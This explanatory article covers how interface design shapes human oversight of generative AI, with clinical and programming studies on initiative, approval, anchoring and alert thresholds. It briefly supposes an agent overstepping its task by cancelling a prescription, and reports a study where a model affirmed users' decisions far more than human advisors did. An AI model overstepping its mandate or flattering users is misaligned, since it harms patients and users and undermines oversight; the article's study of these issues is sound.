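# Human oversight of generative AI outputs through interaction design

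## Who proposes, who evaluates and who controls

When a person and a generative AI system make text, images, code or other content together, the software's interface largely determines who proposes a version, who judges it, and who can still change or stop it. Interaction design is the part of software design that covers these choices. It matters for oversight because the person responsible for the result can correct only what the interface shows, and only when and how the interface allows.

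Doctors' replies to patients are a good example. Messages from patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to a study in the medical journal JAMA reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Some physicians already work from AI-drafted answers. Suppose a patient asks whether a new blood-pressure tablet could explain his dizziness. Software could be involved in the doctor's reply in at least four ways.

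| Arrangement | Who proposes the text | Who evaluates it | Who can change or stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor writes, system comments | Doctor | System, then the doctor, who judges the comments | Doctor, throughout |
| System drafts, doctor edits | System | Doctor | Doctor, word by word, before sending |
| System drafts, doctor only clicks send | System | Doctor, in principle | Doctor, but only by not sending |
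| System sends, doctor can recall | System | Doctor, afterwards, if at all | Doctor, but only once the message is out |

The first arrangement is human-led, meaning that the person does the main work of developing the output, and the last two are model-led. The second can be either, since "editing" covers very different amounts of effort. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study of how physicians change such drafts. Messages about clinical interpretation each took the most time to edit, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time in total.

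The doctor gives her sign-off when she formally accepts the finished draft, with or without edits. In the third arrangement, she does this with a single click. If the software sends the message, the click also answers an approval prompt, which is a request that the person allow or refuse one action before the system takes it. The fourth arrangement has no prompt and uses a standing rule, a decision made in advance that the system applies to every later action of a given kind, such as answering all questions about side effects. The doctor can then only override the system, which means replacing, reversing or stopping what it has proposed or is doing. Recalling a message is a weak override because it changes nothing once the patient has read the message and stopped taking the tablet.

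Two biases can distort the doctor's evaluation. Automation bias is accepting a system's output with too little checking because a system produced it. For example, she might glance at the draft and click send because the software is usually right. Anchoring is the influence of the first answer seen on a later judgement, and it can affect her even if she reads every word. If the draft attributes the dizziness to the tablet, she may confirm that the tablet can cause it, tidy the wording, and never ask whether the patient has been eating. A colleague's note could also anchor her. In the first arrangement, she forms a view before seeing the system's comments, so they cannot anchor her first version, though she may still accept them too readily.

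### Autonomy, initiative and authority

The table doesn't show who takes the initiative, meaning who starts a step without a request from the other party. In the second arrangement, the software might write a draft as soon as the patient's message arrives, or only when the doctor presses a button. The software proposes the text in both cases, but it takes the initiative in the first and the doctor does in the second. The doctor has authority in both, meaning the right to decide whether a proposal takes effect.

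*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviews 172 papers on how people and AI share control, many of them about creative work, and distinguishes autonomy, initiative and authority. Autonomy is the ability to choose one's own creative actions, initiative is the ability to contribute proactively, and authority is the power to make decisions and direct the process. Each ranges from fully human to fully AI, with a shared middle, so the framework places a system on three separate scales instead of one.

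A single product can divide autonomy, initiative and authority differently between the person and the system. Issak and colleagues coded ChatGPT as shared in autonomy, because it interprets the request and picks a creative strategy, but as fully human in initiative, because it waits for a prompt, and in authority, because the user decides what to keep. They coded Snake Story, a game in which a person and a model write a tale together, the same way except that initiative is shared, since either side can begin. In four of the six systems they examined, people held all the authority. The exceptions were Shimon, a robot that improvises on the marimba, and LuminAI, an improvising dance partner. Neither makes a finished product to accept or refuse, so they are poor models for overseeing a generated letter to a patient. Two researchers coded the systems from published descriptions and began their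 selection with systems they already knew, so the six examples illustrate the scheme but don't show how common each pattern is.

Autonomy and authority are also less distinct than they appear in the cube. Issak and colleagues illustrate full human autonomy with full AI initiative using a drawing program that offers unprompted ideas, which the artist may accept, modify or ignore. By their own definitions, accepting and ignoring look like acts of authority, and a program that picks its own ideas surely has some autonomy. Initiative and authority are easier to separate, and this distinction matters most in the doctor's case, where software that drafts unasked but cannot send has initiative without authority.

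Not every framework separates initiative from authority. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines autonomy as operational authority, and its five-level scale covers carrying out a task, breaking it into parts and starting it. A designer who wants software that makes suggestions early but decides nothing has no obvious level to choose on this scale.

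"Agency" and "control" are also defined inconsistently. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) reviewed 134 papers from leading conferences on human-computer interaction. They use "agency" to mean intending an outcome, which involves starting an action on purpose and steering it towards a goal. They use "control" to mean the means of bringing the outcome about, such as commands, buttons and settings. Issak and colleagues instead use "control" as the umbrella term for autonomy, initiative and authority, so the two reviews can seem to disagree when they are only defining the word differently. In Zhang, Wang and Yi's terms, a doctor who wants the patient to come in for a blood test has agency, and the edit box gives her control. If she has only a send button, she may know exactly what the reply should say but be unable to change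 it.

Zhang and colleagues catalogued twelve kinds of control mechanism, from help with writing the request to feedback on the result. Some let people accept or reject a suggestion, as in a clinical tool where users can override the software and record their own assessment. Others let people intervene while the system works, as when a cinematographer adjusts a camera robot's path during a shot. Zhang and colleagues also sorted 106 systems by how the AI behaves. In 34 it reacted to what the user did, in 33 it worked alongside the user, and in only 9 did it take independent initiative. These counts are rough. The paper describes one of the remaining categories, "semi-active", once as AI that starts actions under set conditions and once as AI that helps on request, so it is unclear whether the AI or the user starts.

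### From mixed initiative to AI agents

Sharing work in this way is much older than generative AI. J. C. R. Licklider wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and in the 1990s researchers argued over whether software agents should meet users' needs automatically or whether people should stay in charge through graphical interfaces. Introducing *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, Marti Hearst suggested that the person and the software should each contribute what they do best, when it is most useful. In a mixed-initiative system, either one can start the next step of shared work. Hearst's example was AIDE, a program that suggested next steps to people exploring a dataset and also took direction from them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave engineers principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation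 by the user.

*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) divides initiative into two kinds, leading the development of the plan and leading what the conversation is about. Software that tells a doctor a dose looks wrong changes what the conversation is about. If it also proposes another dose, it helps plan the treatment.

Mixed initiative then became popular in creative tools, mostly for making games. Deterding, Hook and Fiebrink (2017) organised a workshop to bring the approach to more interface designers. Their paper, *Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces*, places it between ordinary design software, where the human starts and decides everything, and programs that create by themselves for a human audience. In mixed-initiative tools, both sides suggest, produce, evaluate, modify and select. For example, in Sentient Sketchbook a designer draws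 a rough game map, the program evaluates whether it is playable and offers alternatives, and the designer picks one and changes it. The two swap the roles of proposing and evaluating with each turn, meaning one party's work before the other is due to respond.

Most systems used only a small part of this range. Rezwana and Maher (2022), in *Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI*, drew up a framework of the choices open to a designer. The parties can take turns or work in parallel, and the timing of initiative can be planned or spontaneous. The AI can generate material, evaluate the person's material, or define the concept to work on. There may or may not be a channel for the two to communicate apart from the work itself. Rezwana and Maher then coded 92 systems:

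- 89.1% took turns, and 86.8% fixed the timing of initiative in advance.
- In 79.3% the AI only generated. In a further 15.2% it generated and evaluated.
- In 82.6% the AI had no direct channel to the user, so it could add to a drawing but not comment on it.
- In 21.7% the user had no deliberate channel to the AI either.

The newest of these systems date from 2021, before ChatGPT made it normal to converse with the software. The figures therefore describe an earlier generation of tools, but they show how many of the available options designers had not used.

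Typing a prompt and receiving an output is one of eight kinds of communication in the design space set out in *Exploring the Design Space of Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity Systems* (Lin, Ehsan and colleagues, 2023). The kinds differ in whether the human or the AI starts the communication, whether it elaborates (plans new content) or reflects (comments on existing content), and whether it concerns the whole work or only part of it (local). Prompt-and-output is human-initiated, elaborative and local. When a system flags one doubtful sentence in a doctor's own reply without being asked, the communication is AI-initiated, reflective and local.

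To find out which kinds people value, Lin and colleagues had 185 participants write ten-line stories with two versions of a writing tool. One version offered all eight kinds of communication, and the other lacked one end of one axis. Overall, about 60% preferred the full version on each measure, but the preference depended on what the reduced version lacked. When it could only reflect, 72% to 81% preferred the full version, depending on the question. When it had no human-initiated functions, 65% to 74% did. Removing the AI-initiated functions made no significant difference (41% to 56%). Each comparison involved roughly 30 people, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects. The last result is also weak evidence about software that offers input unprompted, because users had to select the "AI-initiated" functions from a menu.

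With AI agents, the question extends from text to actions. An AI agent is a system built on a generative model that carries out a series of actions with software tools, though usage of the term varies. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI's definition stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Because agents act, they may overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for. For example, an agent asked to draft the reply about dizziness might also cancel the prescription.

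*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, but may be unable to edit its output directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five roles with the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision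 separate from capability, because even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action.

The scale does not measure who takes the initiative, however. Even at the operator level, the agent may make unprompted suggestions, as long as it gets approval before carrying them out. The doctor who can recall a message also fits none of the five roles well, because she has more power than an observer but her role is not to approve anything.

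### What the interface can and cannot change

Autonomy and capability are separate, so a change of interface can turn the doctor from an editor into an approver without changing the model's reliability. If a share *e* of the system's drafts contain a serious error, and the doctor catches and fixes a share *c* of those, then a share *e* × (1 − *c*) of replies reach patients with a serious error. With invented figures of 2% for *e* and 50% for *c*, that is one reply in a hundred.

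Interaction design mainly affects *c*. It determines what the doctor sees (the draft alone, or the draft beside the patient's medication list), when she sees it, and whether she can edit or refuse it, or only recall it. It does not make the model more accurate about blood-pressure tablets. If *c* is zero, as it is before sending in the fourth arrangement, the patient is exposed to the model's full error rate.

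The division is not perfectly sharp. In the story-writing experiment, 61.6% of participants thought the full version gave better responses to the same type of request, although the underlying AI was the same. Lin and colleagues suspect that participants had already improved their stories by steering them, which gave the AI better material. An interface can probably improve output by improving what goes into the model.

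It can also change how good the output seems, separately from how good it is. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) found across 62 papers that systems offering high user control brought more satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership. The review covered only artistic tasks, which seldom have a wrong answer to catch. In a clinic, more trust is welcome only if the drafts are reliable. A doctor who trusts a drafting tool more because she can adjust it may also check its drafts less, which lowers *c* even as she reports a better experience.

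## When the system acts without being asked

Software that drafts a reply the moment a patient's message arrives does so without knowing whether the doctor wants one. The draft saves her some typing if she does, but if she was about to phone the patient, she has to discard text she never requested, which may already have anchored her thinking. In 1999 Horvitz proposed a rule for when software should act despite this uncertainty. His test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and could open the user's calendar and fill in an appointment.

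### Horvitz's rule

The user either wants the action or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The decision depends on two differences between these numbers:

- *b*, the benefit, is how much better acting is than staying silent when the user wants the action.
- *c*, the cost, is how much worse acting is than staying silent when the user does not want it. (This *c* has nothing to do with the share of errors caught in the previous section.)

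Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, given the evidence the software has. On average, acting gains *p* × *b* and loses (1 − *p*) × *c*, so it beats silence when *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*. Rearranged, the rule is to act only when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *b*)

If an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, then *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. If it does nineteen times as much harm, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. A threshold of 0.75 might be enough when the risk is opening a calendar at the wrong moment, while the risk of sending a patient the wrong advice might call for 0.95 or higher.

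The threshold also depends on the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and less of a problem when a large screen has room for the extra window, which lowers it. The threshold is also lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the software fails to help.

Asking is a third option. Horvitz gives it its own pair of utilities, one for when the user wants the action and one for when she does not. A simpler version charges a single cost *q* for the interruption and assumes that she answers correctly. Asking is then worth *p* × *b* − *q*, because the software acts only after a yes. This produces two thresholds:

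- Asking beats silence when *p* > *q*/*b*.
- Acting beats asking when *p* > 1 − *q*/*c*.

With *b* = 1 and *q* = 0.2, the software should start asking when the probability reaches 0.2. It should act without asking when the probability exceeds about 0.93 if *c* = 3, or about 0.99 if *c* = 19. The table gives the average value of each option, with silence worth zero.

| Probability that the user wants it | Ask | Act, if *c* = 3 | Act, if *c* = 19 |
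| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −2.60 | −17.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | −1.00 | −9.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The lower threshold does not depend on *c*, so the danger of an action is a reason for the system to ask first. Only the disruption caused by asking is a reason to say nothing. If *q* exceeds *bc*/(*b* + *c*), which is 0.75 in the first example and 0.95 in the second, asking is never the best option, and a single threshold again separates acting from doing nothing. The same arithmetic applies when a coding agent stops mid-task to ask its user a question.

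LookOut took its probability from a text classifier that Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar, and made LookOut wait longer after longer messages. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the whole week, which does less harm if the guess is wrong.

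### Applying the rule to generative systems

LookOut predicted only whether the user would open the calendar, and it could check each prediction against what the user did soon afterwards. A generative assistant could offer almost anything at any moment, so it is unclear which goal the probability refers to. One approach is to look for signs that the user is open to interruption. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a filter that withholds suggestions while a programmer is typing fast, making frequent corrections or producing many errors. Such signs help to estimate *q*, but they are weak evidence about *p*, because someone with time to spare may still have no use for the suggestion.

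The system could also learn *p* from how users respond to its proposals. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Contextify, an experimental chat tool in which the model proposes ways to reorganise a long conversation, such as moving a digression into its own branch. A proposal takes effect only if the user approves it. Li and colleagues suggest treating accepted, rejected and ignored proposals as evidence of what each user wants.

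That is reasonable for tidying a conversation, but riskier for a diagnosis. Horvitz's rule assumes that whether the user wants the action is settled before the software does anything, but a fluent suggestion can make the user want it. A doctor with no view on the cause of a patient's dizziness may accept a well-written paragraph that attributes it to the tablet, and the system will record a correct prediction. Its estimate of *p* then rises, and it interrupts more often because of evidence it partly produced itself. A designer can get a less biased estimate by generating some suggestions without displaying them and counting how often people reach the same answer alone. Both medical tools described below ran in a condition that hid their suggestions.

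The utilities are also harder to set in a clinic. The harm from a wrong guess by LookOut fell almost entirely on its user, so it made sense to let her choose them. In a clinic, a needless alert takes a few seconds of the clinician's time, while a missed error harms the patient. A clinician who adjusts the threshold after a day of needless alerts may well set it too high for the patient's good. For software that checks for errors, *p* should be the probability that the clinician has made an error worth correcting, not the probability that she wants an alert, since she may be content with the wrong prescription.

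### Programming assistants that volunteer help

Programming suits experiments on initiative because the software can read the work in progress and researchers can count how many tests the finished code passes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students write Python for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also volunteered suggestions. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each student tried one of three proactive versions:

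- "Suggest" waited until the student had been idle for 5 seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or exchange. After a failed run it offered help at once.
- "Suggest and Preview" could also display how a suggestion would change the student's code.
- "Persistent Suggest" cut the 20 seconds to 5, offered five suggestions at a time instead of three, and dropped some of the instructions that guided the model.

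| Version | Increase in test cases passed, against ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest | 18% | 90% |
| Suggest and Preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent Suggest | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. Persistent Suggest therefore still helped students do the work, but many disliked it, calling it "distracting" or "annoying". Students with Persistent Suggest opened more suggestions per task than those with Suggest (9.5 against 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though these differences could be due to chance.

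The proactive assistants' initiative may not explain the whole gain. They could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant could not, so an assistant that read the code but waited for a question might have done as well. Students complained about irrelevant suggestions but never about incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues think the limited tasks may explain this, and warn that correctness could matter more to people who write safety-critical code.

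Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, came closer to isolating the effect of initiative. Eighteen programmers each completed three tasks, using a different version of the same GPT-4 assistant for each. The first version mostly waited for prompts. The second intervened with chat messages and direct edits to the code. The third did the same, but it also used a cursor to show where it was working and allowed conversations attached to particular lines.

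Completion times averaged just under 17 minutes and did not differ significantly between versions, but disruption ratings did. On a seven-point scale, programmers rated disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the one that intervened and 3.78 for the one with the cursor, although the gap between the last two was not significant. Their awareness of what the AI was doing averaged 6.56, 4.17 and 5.44, respectively. For oversight, the awareness ratings matter more than the completion times because a programmer who has not noticed an edit cannot check it.

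Pu and colleagues also logged 398 unprompted interventions. Programmers engaged with 53.3% of them and did not engage with 34.7%, while 12.1% disrupted their work. Engagement was highest after a change of several lines (73.1%), after the programmer wrote a comment in the code (69.2%) and after a run of the program (66.7%). Comments were still an unreliable trigger, because some people write them as notes to themselves. Idleness was a worse trigger, because programmers who had stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to try the problem themselves before getting help.

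This seems to conflict with the popularity of Suggest, which also used idleness as its cue. Wrong guesses may have been less disruptive in Suggest because it displayed one-line summaries in a side panel, which a student could easily ignore, while the assistant Pu and colleagues built could change the code itself.

Errors are an ambiguous cue too. The telemetry filter treats many errors as a reason not to intervene, but most of the programmers in Pu and colleagues' study welcomed help when they were stuck, though two feared that unrequested debugging help would introduce more bugs. The programmers experienced 4 disruptions while debugging, compared with 18 while writing planned code.

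Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, 2026) followed 15 professional developers through five days of their own work in a code editor from JetBrains, Kuo and Sergeyuk's employer. The editor offered suggestions through a small notification, which developers could open, dismiss or ignore.

| When the notification appeared | Number | Opened | Dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
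| After the developer committed (saved a finished batch of) changes | 155 | 52% | Not reported separately |
| After the developer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

In Horvitz's terms, each notification is a question worth asking when *p* > *q*/*b*, where *p* is the chance that the developer wants the review, *q* is the burden of the interruption, and *b* is the value of a wanted review. If opening a notification counts as wanting the review, a notification after a commit is worthwhile if *q* is less than 52% of *b*. After a rejected edit, the limit is 31%. Both limits are probably too high, because developers may open a suggestion without benefiting from it. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

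People also spent less time on help they had not requested. Developers in the JetBrains study took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy a volunteered suggestion and 101.4 seconds for one they had asked for. In Pu and colleagues' study, the times were about 19 seconds with the proactive versions and 34.5 seconds with the version that waited to be asked. Both teams interpret the difference as efficiency, and good timing may well explain some of it. But people may also ask for help with harder problems, and they may check volunteered code less carefully. One programmer in Pu and colleagues' study said the generated code "looks very convincing". Neither team planted errors in the suggestions to test whether people would catch them.

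The evidence on control is mixed. In interviews, six of the 18 programmers worried about relying too much on the AI and losing control, and one described "fighting against the AI" over the plan for the code. Four programmers, including one of those six, felt they had stayed in charge, and questionnaire responses about the sense of control did not differ significantly between versions. Preferences also varied in the JetBrains study, where one developer wanted to summon the assistant with a keyboard shortcut and another wanted it to take over without asking. This variation is a good reason to let users set the thresholds themselves, as LookOut did, at least when they also bear the consequences.

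### A diagnostic assistant that suggests throughout the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a medical assistant that listens to the consultation and continuously displays likely diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform, with no threshold for when to intervene. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. The study randomized whether the doctor could see the assistant in each consultation. After each one, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

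The correct diagnosis was among the three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. It came first in 57% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant lasted about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer. The comparison somewhat favors the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

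The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in over a third of the consultations. To measure overreliance, Cusacovich and colleagues also generated suggestions for the unassisted consultations but hid them from the doctors. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Doctors often make the same mistakes as the model without seeing its suggestion, so counting only the consultations with visible suggestions would have greatly overstated overreliance.

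The display might have caused the difference of 17 percentage points. If the effect is real, about one wrong suggestion in six changed the doctor's first diagnosis to match it. But with only 98 consultations to compare, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +36.8 points (*P* = .09), so the result is cause for concern but not conclusive.

The assistant appeared to help with hard cases and hurt with easy ones, raising accuracy by 43.9 percentage points in the hardest quarter and lowering it by 7.7 in the easiest. Some of this pattern is probably an artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors had done on them. Cases where those doctors were unlucky therefore count as hard and make the assistant look better. If the pattern holds up, a constant display is a poor fit for ordinary clinics, where most cases are easier than those in the study.

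### AI Consult: silent checks at set points

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a supervised year in practice. In the first version of Penda's AI Consult tool, launched in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to get feedback from a language model. They used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda later tried software that doesn't wait for a request.

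Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which needs no button. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
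- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it before she continues, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

The model checks every visit, although OpenAI, which partnered with Penda on the study, describes the tool as a safety net that activates only when there might be an error. How much the tool interrupts depends on how serious a possible problem it finds. The boundaries between the colours work like Horvitz's two thresholds, except that Penda set them with written instructions and examples instead of numbers. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Incomplete patient histories did too at first, but Penda relaxed that boundary because acting on every alert would have changed its clinicians' routine too drastically.

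Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Penda later added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, where half of the clinicians had access to AI Consult. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. The result is weakened by OpenAI's role in funding the study and taking part in the analysis, and by the raters seeing only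 the written record. AI Consult comments on that record, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant.

The pop-ups achieved little at first. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check still came back red, and ran the tool in a hidden "shadow mode" for clinicians without access to provide a baseline. After a month, the share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts. Penda then introduced coaching, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and sent clinicians their own figures and their rank among their peers. The share then fell substantially. The proportion of visits with a red alert at the first check also fell during the study, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians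 had learned to avoid some errors before the first check. However, the share of visits that end in red does not distinguish clinicians who rightly reject a mistaken alert from those who ignore a correct one.

A later randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval included no effect. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly than the control group's. Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a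 small benefit to patients, so one remains possible.

Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound when she listened to an infant's heart. She credited AI Consult with helping her find what she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

The trial also gives the clearest evidence of how clinicians respond to unrequested advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians seem to have erred more by using too little of this mostly sound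 advice than by accepting too much of it, which is the error automation bias would cause.

### Silent monitoring and constant suggestion

None of the three medical studies directly compared silent monitoring with constant suggestion, and a simulation built from hard cases differs too much from a busy clinic to compare results across the studies. The two designs carry different risks. A constant display reaches the doctor before she has settled on a diagnosis, so it can suggest one she would never have considered, but it can also anchor her to a wrong one. AI Consult responds to what the clinician has already written, so it cannot anchor her first version, but its feedback can correct a mistake only if she changes her mind, possibly in front of the patient.

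Penda's experience suggests that silent monitoring works better than a button that clinicians forget to press, provided that someone also works on getting them to read the alerts. The green tick is the weak point, because a clinician who starts to treat it as clearance may stop looking for serious errors that the model missed, and she has no alert to question. Agweyu and colleagues' panel reviewed red alerts, so its ratings do not show how often the model marked a serious error green.

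## Whether the person or the system goes first

AI Consult receives the clinician's diagnosis before it comments. A language model generates its reply from everything in the prompt, so including her diagnosis can make the same diagnosis more likely in the reply. The system's output may therefore anchor on her answer, just as she may anchor on the system's answer if she sees it first. When the output does anchor on hers, it partly repeats her own opinion and is not a fully independent second opinion.

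Either kind of anchoring makes a second opinion less useful, because the two opinions are no longer independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor misses the right diagnosis in 20% of cases and the system in 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss it in only 2% of cases. If the doctor always adopts the system's answer, both miss it in 10%, and if the system always repeats the doctor's, both miss it in 20%. Real misses overlap somewhat even without anchoring, because some cases are hard for both.

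In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), writers described what anchoring on a system was like. Inline suggestions interrupted their search for ideas as they typed, and they began checking whether they agreed with the AI's ideas instead. One participant deliberately typed fast to keep the assistant from offering suggestions.

When the person decides first, the system may tend to affirm that decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to donate to charity and then discussed the decision with a language model or a human advisor. The model affirmed the participant's decision in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Final donations did not differ significantly between the two groups.

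### Rewrites, suggestions and questions

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared human-led and model-led ways of developing an idea. They asked 486 people in the UK to invent new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers. The AI conditions all used OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- **Model-led:** The participant wrote an idea of at most ten words. The model rewrote it once to make it more original and useful, and the participant could edit the result.
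- **Suggestions (human-led):** The model offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop the chosen one. The participant did the rewriting.
- **Questions (human-led):** The model supplied facts about car features and analogies from other fields to inspire alternatives. It then asked questions about the idea the participant had picked.
- **Ordinary chat:** The participant could use the model freely, and it had no special instructions.
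- **No AI:** The participant worked alone.

Participants in the first three conditions wrote an initial idea before the model contributed anything. The experiment therefore tested who leads after the first turn, which differs slightly from who goes first.

Four people from the innovation department of a large carmaker rated each idea for originality and usefulness, and the average of these ratings was its quality score. To measure diversity, Maier and colleagues converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated its distance from the average of the other ideas in the same condition. Participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7 and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

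| Condition | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |

Effect sizes here are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Compared with no AI, the model-led condition raised quality by 0.55 and questions raised it by 0.36. Suggestions (0.13) and ordinary chat (0.02) made no significant difference. Questions produced more diverse ideas than the model-led condition (*d* = 0.76) and a stronger sense of ownership (*d* = 0.57), although people who worked alone felt the most ownership. Questions took much more effort than the model-led condition (*d* = 0.86), but hardly more than working without AI.

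The two human-led conditions had quite different results. In their abstract, Maier and colleagues credit "the reflective, human-led mode" with better ideas and with preserving diversity and ownership, but only the question condition had all of these benefits. The suggestion condition took almost as much effort, yet it was not significantly better than the model-led condition on diversity or ownership, or than working alone on quality. Keeping the person in the lead was evidently not enough, likely because people can adopt a suggestion as it stands, while a question requires them to come up with something. But the question condition also included the facts and analogies, which may explain some of its benefits.

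Maier and colleagues coded 20 randomly chosen conversations per condition to see what participants had added. In the model-led condition, 18 of the 20 participants (90%) accepted the rewrite without elaborating on it. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. With suggestions, 25% added nothing and 55% made minor additions, mostly details the model had already proposed. With questions, 60% elaborated substantially and the other 40% went further and added something new. One participant's idea began as using car cameras for video calls and became a system for detecting threats after the model mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared.

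The 90% figure suggests that people make little use of an edit box when it already contains a polished version. It is not a measure of automation bias, because the experts rated the model-led ideas highest, so accepting the rewrite was often sensible, and none of the rewrites contained a planted flaw for participants to catch.

The first study also had a confound, because the ten-word limit applied only to the model-led condition, where Maier and colleagues wanted the model to do most of the creative work. Someone who has written only ten words has less to feel ownership of, and a vague starting point makes the model more likely to produce its usual ideas. Some of the gap in ownership and diversity could come from the limit.

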